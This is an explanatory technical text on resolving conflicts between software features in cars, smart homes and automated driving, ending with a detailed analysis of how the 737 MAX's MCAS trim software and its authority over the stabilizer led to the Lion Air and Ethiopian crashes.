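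Under a priority rule, an engineer can predict the speed from the top-ranked feature alone, but the right ranking may depend on the traffic. With headway control first, the car follows the van safely at 85. If the van turns off and a sports car doing 120 takes its place, headway control that matches the speed of the vehicle ahead will command 120, and the car will break the speed limit. Ranking the limiter first would prevent that but would have sent the car into the van, so neither order works behind both vehicles. Bocovich and Atlee (2014) also note in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* that an engineer may have to consider up to $n!$ orders for $n$ features, which is 6 for three features and about 3.6 million for ten.

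Letting the latest command override earlier ones works for a light switch, because a person who dislikes the result can press it again. In a car, this rule can be dangerous when features send a command only after something changes. Headway control sends 85 when the van appears. Two seconds later the car passes a speed limit sign, the limiter sends 100, and the car accelerates toward the van.

The minimum works behind both vehicles, giving 85 behind the van and 100 behind the sports car. If every requirement is an upper limit $u_i$ on the speed, then

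$$v = \min(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n) \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

so the car respects all the limits at once, whatever the number of features. The average has no such property, and its result also depends on how many features are running. If the carmaker adds a fourth feature that commands 110, the average rises from 98.3 to 101.25 and breaks the speed limit as well, although nothing on the road has changed.

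Switching a feature off removes its commands. Switching off cruise control leaves the commands for 100 and 85, so the car still needs another rule. It also needs a way to decide when to turn cruise control back on. If cruise control stays off after the van has gone, the car may have no feature that commands a cruising speed. If it returns automatically, the car may accelerate just as the driver is slowing for an exit.

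### When the lowest command is dangerous

Taking the minimum is safe only when the smaller command is the safer one. For braking, the larger command is safer, so the rule must take the maximum. Suppose the van stops suddenly 50 meters ahead, and headway control commands 30 percent of full braking while an emergency feature commands 80 percent. If full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², stopping from 85 km/h takes about 116 meters at 30 percent and 44 meters at 80 percent. The car would hit the van under the minimum rule but stop in time under the maximum.

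Choosing the minimum can be wrong even for speed. If a radar mistakes an overhead sign for a stopped vehicle, headway control may command 0 km/h on a motorway with a truck close behind. Under a priority rule, the car would follow that false command only if headway control ranked first. Under the minimum rule, any feature that sends a target speed can stop the car, so each added feature is another possible source of a false stop.

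### Priority in a connected home

Zave and colleagues designed a priority rule for connected homes that avoids some of these failures. The arbiter for each actuator keeps a list of the features' current settings and passes on the highest-ranked one. A feature can also send "don't care", which removes its setting from the list. If two settings have the same rank, the later one wins. Their main example is a front-door lock with four features, listed here from highest to lowest priority:

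1. Electronic operation locks or unlocks the door when a person uses the panel beside it.
2. Intruder defense locks the door when sensors detect a possible intruder behind the house.
3. Hands-free entry unlocks the door when a resident's car arrives.
4. Night lock keeps the door locked at night.

The panel outranks intruder defense because people may know things the sensors have not detected. For example, a resident running from an intruder has to be able to get in. A command from the panel lasts one minute, so if someone unlocks the door at night, night lock locks it again when the minute is up. During the day there may be no setting on the list, and the lock stays as the last command left it.

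An overruled command can still take effect later, when the user no longer expects it. In one scenario, a resident drives home and hands-free entry sends a command to unlock the front door, valid for three minutes. At about the same time, a squirrel sets off intruder defense, which has priority, so the door stays locked. The resident sees the alert, goes around to the back, finds the squirrel and enters by the back door. By then intruder defense has withdrawn its command but the hands-free command has not expired, so the front door unlocks while the resident believes it is locked. Zave and colleagues therefore recommend that a feature acting on a person's request cancel its command as soon as a higher-priority one overrules it.

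For an actuator with a range of settings, such as a dimmer switch, features can send limits instead of exact values. The arbiter goes down the ranking and keeps each limit that is compatible with those it has already kept. In the car, headway control could send "at most 85", the limiter "at most 100", and cruise control, ranked last, "at most 110, as fast as possible", which gives a result of 85. Behind the sports car, headway control sends "at most 120", so the limiter's 100 applies. The earlier priority rule failed because headway control sent an exact speed when it needed only an upper limit.

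The same design can restrict the authority of other features. Switching a furnace on and off too quickly can damage it, so a high-ranked feature repeats each new setting and holds it for five minutes. Only an emergency shutoff can override it.

Zave and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the lock's behavior. Twenty employees of a large company read a 350-word manual and gave the state of the lock in 20 situations. They were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is encouraging for a household product, but they still got about one answer in eight wrong when they had just read the manual and were under no pressure.

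The rule works only for actuators that can take a new setting at any moment, so it doesn't work for commands that start a longer action, such as parking a car.

### Features that tolerate being overruled

Canceling an overruled command prevents surprises but leaves the feature inactive until something triggers it again. Around 2008, D'Souza, Gopinathan and colleagues instead proposed features that keep sending usable commands after being overruled. The group, from the Indian Institute of Science and a General Motors laboratory in Bangalore, described these features in *Conflict-Tolerant Real-Time Features*.

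Conflict-tolerant specifications treat a feature's output as advice. At each moment, the feature lists the next actions it permits, one of which may be to let time pass. An ordinary specification covers only histories in which the system has always followed the advice, so it doesn't define what should happen after the system has followed another feature instead. A conflict-tolerant specification defines the feature's advice after every possible history.

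Suppose a feature has to release one unit of lubricant every second. An ordinary specification doesn't define what the feature should do after an early or late release. One conflict-tolerant version always waits one second after the last release, even if that release was early or late. Another waits two seconds after an early release and half a second after a late one. The two versions behave identically as long as nothing interferes, but their designers had different intentions, which the ordinary specification cannot express.

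The paper's main example has two features that control the motor for a car's door locks. Crash safety must unlock the doors within 15 seconds of a crash. Overheat protection keeps the motor from burning out when, for instance, children play with the remote key. After three lock operations within 30 seconds, it forbids unlocking for 180 seconds. The features conflict in the following sequence:

1. The doors lock at 1, 5 and 9 seconds. Overheat protection now forbids unlocking until 189 seconds.
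2. The car crashes at 14 seconds. Crash safety requires the doors to unlock by 29 seconds.
3. Crash safety has priority, so the doors unlock at 29 seconds.
4. The crash was minor, and someone locks the doors again at 33 seconds.

Overheat protection has kept track of the motor throughout. The operations at 5, 9 and 33 seconds again make three within 30 seconds, so the feature forbids unlocking until 213 seconds. If the system had switched the feature off at the crash, the feature could have lost count and left the motor unprotected.

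The rule for combining advice is still based on priority. Let $A_B$ be the set of actions that the car can physically take, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the actions that the higher-ranked and lower-ranked features permit. The permitted set is

$$A = \begin{cases} A_B \cap A_1 \cap A_2 & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ A_B \cap A_1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The system follows both features when they have an action in common, and otherwise follows only the higher-ranked one. The top-ranked feature always meets its specification. D'Souza and colleagues prove that the system follows every other feature except when all of that feature's advice conflicts with features ranked above it.

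Cruise control could use the same idea. Many speed controllers add up the difference between the target and actual speed over time, and open the throttle further as the total grows. If cruise control keeps adding to this total while headway control holds the car at 85 for ten minutes, it may command far too much throttle when the van turns off. A conflict-tolerant version would take into account that the car had not been following its commands.

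This approach takes more work because the designer has to decide what each feature should do after every kind of interference. Some conflict-tolerant specifications cannot be met even when the ordinary version can, and the automatic check grows exponentially with the number of clocks in the specification. Since the method still ranks features, it would not have helped the car that met a van and then a sports car, unless the features sent limits instead of exact speeds.

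### One rule for each variable

Bocovich and Atlee objected that most existing rules favor some features over others. Their alternative, variable-specific resolution, assigns a separate rule to each variable the software controls. A car might use the lowest acceleration commanded and the highest brake pressure. The arbiter for a variable receives all the commands for it but needs no information about which features sent them or how many features there are.

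Steering shows why the variables need different rules. Suppose one feature detects a drift to the left and steers right, while another detects swaying and steers left to correct it. Neither the lower nor the higher of the two angles is inherently safer. Bocovich and Atlee suggest using the average, which takes both corrections into account.

Some ranking remains. Each command carries a category, such as "driver" or "safety", and the arbiter considers the highest category first. The developer of a new feature must choose a category for its commands but does not have to place the feature in a complete ranking.

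They tried the approach on 24 automotive features, using specifications from an industrial partner. The features controlled only eight variables, and more than one feature controlled six of these:

| Variable | Categories, highest first | Rule within a category |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver, safety, other | Minimum |
| Steering | Driver, other | Average |
| Brake pressure | Safety, driver, other | Maximum, but average for safety commands when the car is swaying |
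| Warning light | None | Show each in turn, strongest first |
| Warning chime | None | Most urgent |
| Cabin air flow | Air quality, temperature | Maximum |

Twenty-four features form 276 pairs and nearly 17 million combinations, so writing six rules is much less work than writing one for each pair or combination. In the three-speed example, only the limiter and headway control count as safety features, so the arbiter ignores cruise control and takes the lower of their two speeds, 85 rather than 100.

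Bocovich and Atlee prove that the combined output contains no conflicts, meaning incompatible values for the same variable, and that each arbiter produces exactly one result if its developer has written the rule correctly. But commands for different variables can still interfere. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator while a safety feature commands the brakes. The driver has priority for acceleration and the safety feature has priority for brake pressure, so both commands go through, and the engine and brakes may work against each other even though the theorem holds. Bocovich and Atlee acknowledge that brake pressure affects acceleration and leave such dependencies to future work. They also note that anti-lock braking and cruise control could make the car shudder by alternately raising and lowering the acceleration.

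Bocovich and Atlee used the case study to test whether their language could express useful rules. They did not run a car, even in simulation. They say in a footnote that whether they chose the right resolutions doesn't matter for their purposes.

### Separating the goal from the actuator

Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, addressed several of these problems and tested the rules in a driving simulator. Their main change was to separate a feature's goal from how the car achieves it. Cruise control, the speed limiter and headway control send commands about speed, which a resolution module combines into one acceleration. The module sends this to the throttle software if it is positive and to the brake software if it is negative, so it can no longer command both at once.

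The separation also lets one controller work out the best throttle setting for the combined speed. Throttle and brake controllers make fine adjustments for the car's motion, the slope of the road and fuel use, so averaging two throttle settings would probably give a setting that suits neither purpose.

In the 2014 version, a command was always an exact value. Now a feature can send a target value, a rate of change, or a bound that the value should not cross. In one simulation, cruise control aimed for 100 km/h while the limiter was set to keep the car below 90. When the limiter sent target speeds, it had to slow the car each time the car went over 90, so the speed fluctuated. With a bound of 90 always in place, the speed was much steadier.

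For speed, the module's basic calculation is

$$a = \min\left(\frac{b - v}{T},\; \frac{t - v}{T},\; r\right),$$

where $v$ is the current speed, $b$ the lowest bound, $t$ the lowest target, $r$ the lowest acceleration that any feature has commanded, and $T$ a fixed time for reaching the new speed. The term with $b$ applies only when the car is above the bound. Suppose the car is doing 95 km/h and $T$ is 5 seconds, a value chosen for illustration. Cruise control's target of 110 would require an acceleration of 0.83 m/s², and headway control's bound of 85 requires −0.56. The module chooses −0.56, and the car slows down.

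The modules for some variables have to share information. A speed that is safe on a straight road may be too high for a bend, so the steering module sends its next angle to the speed module, which uses it to calculate a further bound on speed. This bound is meant to keep the sideways acceleration below 1.176 m/s². At speed $v$ on a bend of radius $R$, the sideways acceleration is $v^2/R$, so a car traveling at 85 km/h has to slow down for any bend with a radius under about 475 meters. The information has to flow in only one direction, because if the steering module also waited for the speed module's result, neither could finish. Two variables that depend on each other therefore need a combined module or have to use slightly old values.

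Other conflicts don't fit this scheme. Anti-lock braking and traction control both use the brakes, but for unrelated purposes and with precise timing. Zibaeenejad and colleagues doubt that a general rule could combine them acceptably, so they leave such features to specially designed control software. The interference between cruise control and traction control on the slippery road would need that kind of software, and so would the handover between the two kinds of braking in the 2010 Prius.

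Actions that take time, such as an automatic lane change, also have their own rules. Before the lane change begins, the feature requests permission from every module it will affect. A module denies the request if another such action is under way or a relevant warning is active. Once the lane change has started, its commands take priority, and only the driver or an emergency feature can stop it.

### The simulated drive

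Zibaeenejad and colleagues started from public descriptions of 22 Bosch driver-assistance and safety features. They left out four that act directly on particular actuators, two that needed sensors the simulator didn't support, and automatic parking, which they considered too complicated. Of the remaining 15, seven affect speed, lane keeping affects steering, lane changing affects both, and six only issue warnings. Three resolution modules handled speed, steering and warnings.

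After testing features separately and in smaller groups, they ran a longer scenario in three phases:

1. The car is doing 75 km/h. Cruise control is set to 100, and the limit is 90. The speed rises smoothly to 90 and stays there.
2. After 11 seconds, a car doing 80 cuts in. The simulated car brakes sharply until it has a safe gap, then speeds up again to match the other car. At 15 seconds the driver requests a lane change, but there is a vehicle in the blind spot and the steering module refuses.
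3. The vehicle leaves the blind spot. The driver asks again, the car changes lanes, and its speed returns smoothly to 90.

In other tests, headway control restored a safe gap faster when it could send rates of change. When the car entered a bend too fast, sudden steering changes still pushed the sideways acceleration above the limit, and the speed module then slowed the car to reduce that acceleration.

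The drive is good evidence for combining speed bounds by taking their minimum, but much weaker evidence for averaging steering commands, because the steering module apparently never had two commands to average. Only lane keeping and lane changing steer, and an active lane change has priority. The published rule also averages emergency steering commands. If one emergency feature steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, the average could send the car straight into it.

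The blind-spot warning can prevent a lane change from starting, but the modules ignore it once the change is under way. If another car moves into the blind spot halfway through, the maneuver continues unless the driver or an emergency feature intervenes. If one of them does, the lane-change feature neither returns the car to its old lane nor finishes the move. Zibaeenejad and colleagues plan to try both options in later work. They also point out that they wrote the simulated features themselves and tested only one longer action and one pair of linked variables.

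### Scaling the rule and scaling the guarantee

Default rules are useful because an engineer can write six of them and then add new features without revisiting the old ones. Zibaeenejad and colleagues accept that the results will sometimes be worse than a solution designed for each combination. That is reasonable for a thermostat or a fan, but for a car's brakes, engineers need some assurance that the result is safe even in combinations nobody has examined.

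Taking the minimum of the commands can guarantee a safe result for any number of features, as long as every feature sends a correct upper limit and lower values remain safer. With averaging, each added feature may turn an acceptable result into a dangerous one.

The designer of a new feature can also put its commands in the wrong category. Bocovich and Atlee admit that a new feature might require a different rule for an existing variable, which would weaken their claim that engineers can leave the old rules alone. Their brake rule already needed an exception for a swaying car. A default like this is probably a good starting point for a safety-critical system, but engineers would still have to test it where its assumptions may fail.

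### Searching for faulty rules in automated driving

Some companies instead write detailed rules for particular situations. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, studied two automated driving systems from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. Each had the same four features:

- Adaptive cruise control follows the car ahead at a safe distance.
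- Traffic sign recognition obeys speed limits and stop signs.
- Pedestrian protection brakes for people.
- Emergency braking brakes for other objects.

At each step, an arbiter chose which feature's command to carry out, but the two systems used different rules. Such rules can get complicated even with four features. Suppose a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead accelerates through it. Cruise control commands acceleration, and traffic sign recognition commands braking. Braking is right if the car can stop safely, but that depends on its speed, the road, the weather and the distance to the vehicle behind.

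The team wanted to find situations in which the arbiter's choice caused an accident or broke a traffic rule. Each test specified the starting positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign, and one of ten levels of fog. The search program ran each test in a simulator, scored it, and altered the most promising tests to make new ones.

The score guided the search in stages. For each branch of the arbiter's code and each safety requirement, it was

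$$\Omega = \begin{cases} d_1 + 2 & \text{if the test has not reached the branch,} \\ d_2 + 1 & \text{if it has, without an unsafe override,} \\ d_3 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each $d$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the test is from the next stage. An unsafe override occurs when the arbiter commands less braking or more acceleration than the feature responsible for the requirement. The last distance, $d_3$, measures how close the car comes to breaking the requirement, for example by hitting the pedestrian. When $d_3$ reaches zero, the search has found a failure. The team then repeated the test with only the responsible feature running, and attributed the failure to an interaction if the car met the requirement.

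They compared this score with two simpler ones, running each search 20 times on each system for 12 hours at a time. The average numbers of interaction failures were:

| Aim of the search | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Reach every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Reach every branch and break requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Also look for unsafe overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches reached every branch of the arbiter's code, which is full coverage by a common measure of testing, yet the simplest search missed most of the failures that the best one found. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random. The engineers had not known about any of the four and agreed that interactions had caused them.

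The definition of an unsafe override assumes that harder braking is always safer. The simulation had no vehicle behind the car, so it could not have revealed a collision caused by braking too hard. The same assumption makes it attractive to choose the lowest commanded speed, and it fails in the same situations.

### Repairing the order of the rules

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, then tried to correct such faults automatically. They worked with two industrial systems that had the same four kinds of features and 204 rules each. Four features form only 11 combinations of two or more, so most of the rules must have distinguished between situations, such as different speeds and distances.

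The arbiter goes through the rules in order and uses the first one whose condition is true. A simplified version of the list is as follows:

1. If a pedestrian is near and a collision is close, use pedestrian protection.
2. If another object is in the way and a collision is close, use emergency braking.
3. If the car is slower than the vehicle ahead, use cruise control.
4. If the car is over the speed limit and near the sign, use traffic sign recognition.
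5. If there is a stop sign, use traffic sign recognition.

A car following a faster vehicle past a 50 km/h sign fails to slow down, because the third rule applies before the arbiter gets to the fourth. The sports car in the earlier example failed in the same way. The repair program swapped the two rules and increased the distance at which the speed limit rule takes effect, so the car would start slowing before it reached the sign.

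The program, called ARIEL, starts with tests that the system fails. It looks for rules that were in use when each failure occurred and gives more weight to severe failures, such as a collision at high speed. It then changes a threshold or an operator in a suspicious rule, or moves the rule up or down the list, and runs all the tests again. ARIEL keeps partial repairs in an archive, so it can build on a change that fixes one failure while searching for fixes to the others.

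Running all the tests once took 20 minutes for one system and 30 for the other, so ARIEL could try only a few dozen changes a day. It still repaired every failure in all 20 runs on each system, in an average of 5 hours for the first and 11 for the second. A random search that could also make several changes at once fixed everything in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second. A standard genetic method never succeeded because it spent too long evaluating groups of candidates.

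Three of the six faults involved only wrong thresholds or operators, two involved only the order of the rules, and one involved both. When asked how they would fix the failures, the engineers nearly always suggested adding a rule. But they found ARIEL's changes understandable and preferred them, because long rule lists are hard to maintain and a new rule can introduce new faults. ARIEL cannot add rules, so it cannot repair a list that omits a situation.

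A repair counts as successful if the system passes its tests, nine for one system and seven for the other. These tests covered all the code for the rules, but the 2018 experiment had shown that many failures can remain even with such coverage. In the simplified list, for example, the stop sign rule still comes below the cruise control rule after the repair, so a car that is within the speed limit and slower than the vehicle ahead would follow it past a stop sign. The full set of 204 rules may well handle this case, but an engineer would need another test to find out.

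ARIEL also runs only before the car is on the road, and the order of the rules is fixed from then on. In later research, including Chu and colleagues' work on drones, the software calculates a resolution from the features' requirements while the machine is running.

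## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2012 to 2019: how a change of authority made an interaction deadly

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing set rules for conflicting commands to the stabilizer, and these gave the pilots priority over the automatic trim software, MCAS. Two of the airplanes still crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board, after MCAS had repeatedly trimmed them nose-down. The pilots could interrupt MCAS at any time, but it moved the stabilizer faster than they could move it back, and it started again a few seconds after each correction.

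### Everything that could move the tail

In her 2021 lecture, Atlee shows eight features that affected the airplane's pitch controls:

| Feature | Operated by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Pilot | Moves the elevator |
| Elevator feel computer | Software | Changes the force needed to move the column |
| Mach trim | Software | Adjusts the elevator at high speed |
| Trim wheels | Pilot | Turn the stabilizer's jackscrew by hand |
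| Electric trim switches | Pilot | Run the trim motor from under the pilot's thumb |
| Autopilot trim | Software | Runs the trim motor when the autopilot is on |
| Speed trim | Software | Runs the trim motor in manual flight to help hold a steady speed |
| MCAS | Software | Runs the trim motor nose-down in manual flight at a high angle of attack |

Five of the eight acted on the stabilizer, and four of those shared one electric motor. KNKT, whose final report on the Lion Air crash appeared in October 2019, describes three ways in which a pilot could overrule the software:

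- Pressing a thumb switch disconnected the autopilot and overrode any automatic trim command.
- Pulling or pushing the column kept the motor from trimming the opposite way. This was the column cutoff.
- Moving either of two cutout switches, just behind the thrust levers, removed power from the motor.

A pilot could also grab the trim wheel, which turned whenever the stabilizer moved, and hold it still.

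MCAS weakened the first three protections. It kept running when the pilot pulled the column, and it resumed five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switch. The cutout switches stopped it but also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

### Why Boeing added MCAS and gave it more authority

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737 instead of designing a new airplane. The 737 sits close to the ground, so the engines had to go farther forward and higher. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes the effect on a certification maneuver called a wind-up turn, in which the pilot flies a tight turn at a high angle of attack. US rules call for smooth handling in this maneuver, but on the MAX the pilot felt the control column's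 resistance slacken partway through the pull. According to a website that Bergstra and Burgess quote, this happened because at high angles of attack the engine housings produce lift ahead of the airplane's center of gravity, which pitches the nose up.

Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it added software called MCAS. MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down as the angle of attack rose, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose.

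Boeing said MCAS was there only for handling, which Bergstra and Burgess find very plausible, while other commentators still treat it as stall protection. Its purpose affects how the software should use the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS should act when either sensor reads high if the main danger is a stall that nobody catches, but only when both do if a false alarm is worse. Boeing's version read one sensor at a time, switching sides from flight to flight, so it had neither safeguard.

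The first version activated only when both the angle of attack and the load on the wings were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the airplane also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's program leaders approved a version that also worked at lower speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees (Atlee gives 2.4). According to KNKT, the delivered software had only three conditions for activation: manual flight, retracted flaps, and an angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed.

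The larger movement made sense for its purpose. Halving the speed cuts the pressure of the oncoming air to a quarter, so the stabilizer has to move four times as far for the same effect, 2.4 degrees instead of 0.6. But the same movement has a much stronger effect if the airplane then dives and picks up speed.

Boeing had already used a feature called MCAS, with much less authority, on a military tanker, the KC-46. The House committee reports that the tanker's version moved the stabilizer only once per activation, used at least two sensors, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column. Boeing therefore knew of other ways to settle the conflict. Bergstra and Burgess could find no public explanation of what the tanker's version was for, so its rules may not have suited the MAX.

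### Why pulling the column didn't stop it

On earlier 737s, a pilot who felt the nose dropping and pulled back on the column also cut off any nose-down trim, without having to think about the stabilizer. MCAS couldn't work with that cutoff. Satcom Guru (2018), a website by an engineer who started his career at Boeing, explained the likely reason soon after the first crash. In a wind-up turn the pilot is already pulling hard, so the cutoff would have blocked MCAS before it did anything.

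KNKT confirms that Boeing modified the switching unit on the first officer's side so that pulling the column no longer blocked nose-down trim while MCAS was active. The cutoff worked normally at all other times, which made this exception hard to discover. Satcom Guru wrote that a failure to stop the trim by pulling the column would be "completely unexpected and confusing".

Boeing also changed the two cutout switches. On the previous model, the 737 NG, one of them cut off only automatic trim, so a crew could turn that off and keep trimming with their thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch cut off both automatic trim and the thumb switches. A crew who wanted to stop MCAS for good had to move the stabilizer with the hand wheel from then on, and the wheel gets harder to turn as the air loads on the tail increase. More than two weeks after the Lion Air crash, Satcom Guru still said that an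 autopilot cutout switch would turn off MCAS without disabling the thumb switches. If a former Boeing engineer could get this wrong, many pilots probably did too.

### Nine seconds down, twelve and a half back

According to Atlee, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. With the flaps up, the pilots' thumb switches moved it at 0.2, and other automatic trim at no more than 0.09. A full MCAS activation therefore took

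$$\frac{2.5}{0.27} \approx 9.3 \text{ seconds},$$

and the pilot needed

$$\frac{2.5}{0.2} = 12.5 \text{ seconds}$$

to undo it. If MCAS runs for $m$ seconds and the pilot then trims nose-up for $t$ seconds, the stabilizer ends up displaced by

$$\Delta = 0.2\,t - 0.27\,m$$

degrees, where a negative number means nose-down. To break even, the pilot has to hold the switch for 1.35 times as long as MCAS ran.

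With an accurate sensor, the nose would drop, the angle of attack would fall, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to its earlier position. A sensor stuck at a high reading prevented that last step. According to KNKT, when the pilots corrected the trim with the thumb switch, they also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command.

The designers assumed that pilots would trim all the way back each time. The next table shows what happens if they don't, and MCAS runs for its full 9.3 seconds in every round:

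| Pilot holds the switch for | Pilot undoes | Left after one round | Left after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.6° | 1.9° | 5.7° |
| 6 seconds | 1.2° | 1.3° | 3.9° |
| 9 seconds | 1.8° | 0.7° | 2.1° |
| 12.5 seconds | 2.5° | 0° | 0° |

At the illustrative ratio of 2.5 degrees of elevator to one of stabilizer, countering the 5.7 degrees of stabilizer in the first row would take more than 14 of the elevator's 15 degrees. One round takes about 20 seconds, so a crew could reach that point in a minute.

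The pilot's switch moved the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, so a three-second press would have fully reversed the 0.6 degrees commanded by the first version of MCAS. The same press was no longer enough after the redesign, which left the switch unchanged.

In the terms used for other arbiters, this was a priority rule that gave the pilot the highest priority. But the rule decided only the motor's direction at each moment and did not account for the stabilizer's resulting position, so a pilot could override the software every time and still lose control of the airplane.

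### What Boeing assumed about the crew

Safety engineers rank possible aircraft system failures by severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the airplane, and does not allow any single fault to cause one. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme maneuvers such as the wind-up turn. This classification helped justify having MCAS rely on a single sensor. Satcom Guru argues that relying on one sensor would have been hard to defend if a failure could be worse than major.

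The classification depended on how the crew would respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would first pull back on the column and then trim out the force, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS*. It expected them to react to a runaway stabilizer within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification could not find studies supporting the FAA's figures.

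Boeing had some evidence of its own that four seconds was optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot dealt with a runaway in about that time with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic because the airplane had gained too much speed. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow and design for the worse case. Boeing repeated the finding about the slower response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, using almost the same words even after MCAS's authority had grown to four times its original level. The House committee found no sign that anyone had shown the finding to the FAA.

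The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had also not covered all the alerts that could accompany an unwanted activation. A false angle-of-attack reading also vibrates the control column and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. A crew facing all this at once has several checklists to choose from, most of which don't cover the stabilizer.

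Boeing's engineers raised the possibility of repeated activation. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS was undoing his trim during a low-speed maneuver. One engineer told a colleague that he didn't think this was a safety matter, except that a pilot who kept opposing MCAS might eventually end up with the stabilizer far out of position. Another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants at a June 22 meeting decided that a false reading required no redesign, since other systems would also react to it and the effect of MCAS was small in comparison.

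After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. That is true only if the crew hold the trim switch for at least 1.35 times as long as MCAS ran, after every activation. When KNKT's investigators tried the scenario in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move once the uncorrected trim had built up to the amount produced by two activations.

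### Lion Air 610

On October 28, 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX that was less than three months old. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the control column vibrated throughout and MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches and continued to Jakarta. After landing, they reported some of the faults but didn't mention the vibration or their use of the switches.

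The airplane took off again the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The captain's column began to vibrate as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Two minutes later the flaps were fully up, and MCAS ran for about 10 seconds. It moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units, where a unit is one degree and 0 is the nose-down limit.

The captain trimmed back and asked for the flaps again. MCAS doesn't operate with the flaps out, so it stopped. MCAS would have stayed off if the crew had left the flaps out, but they had no way of knowing that. At 6:25:27 local time the flaps were up again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed.

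Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed against it. The durations in KNKT's log add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS and about 122 seconds of nose-up trim from the pilots. At the rates given above, that is 26 degrees down and 24 degrees up. The captain probably didn't know that a particular piece of software was counteracting his inputs, but he trimmed for almost long enough to cancel its effect. The recorded trim positions stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units.

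The captain had little attention left for anything else. The first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read it aloud, while a controller kept giving them new headings. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer. The checklist for that problem would have led them to the cutout switches.

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline includes no remark about how long he had been holding the thumb switch. The first officer trimmed for three seconds and brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units. The last minute went as follows:

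| Time | Trim command | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
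| 6:31:46 | First officer, 2 seconds | | |
| 6:31:53 | MCAS, until the recording ends | | |

By the time the stabilizer reached 0.3 units, MCAS had run for 23 seconds and the first officer had trimmed for 8. The formula gives 1.6 − 6.2, or 4.6 degrees nose-down. The recorded change was 5.1 degrees, which is close given that the durations are rounded to whole seconds. The first officer told the captain that the airplane was flying down, and the captain replied that it was okay. By 6:31:46 the airplane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

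The first officer was pulling hard on the column all this time. On an earlier 737, that would have stopped the nose-down trim.

### Ethiopian 302

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, 2018, that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and directed pilots to the runaway stabilizer procedure. It didn't mention MCAS, which Boeing first explained in a separate message four days later. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, therefore had information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked.

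The left sensor failed just after takeoff, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and the crew tried to keep control with the autopilot. It disconnected after about half a minute. The flaps were up by then, so all the conditions for MCAS were in place. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019), which investigated the crash for Ethiopia, set out the trim movements in its preliminary report:

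| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS runs for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 5:40:12 | Brief nose-up trim by the crew | to 2.4 |
| 5:40:20 | MCAS runs again | to 0.4 |
| 5:40:28 | Longer nose-up trim by the crew | to 2.3 |
| 5:40:35 | First officer calls for the cutout switches | |
| 5:40:41 | MCAS commands nose-down trim, but the motor has no power | no movement |
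| 5:43:11 | Two brief nose-up inputs | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 5:43:20 | MCAS runs for 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |

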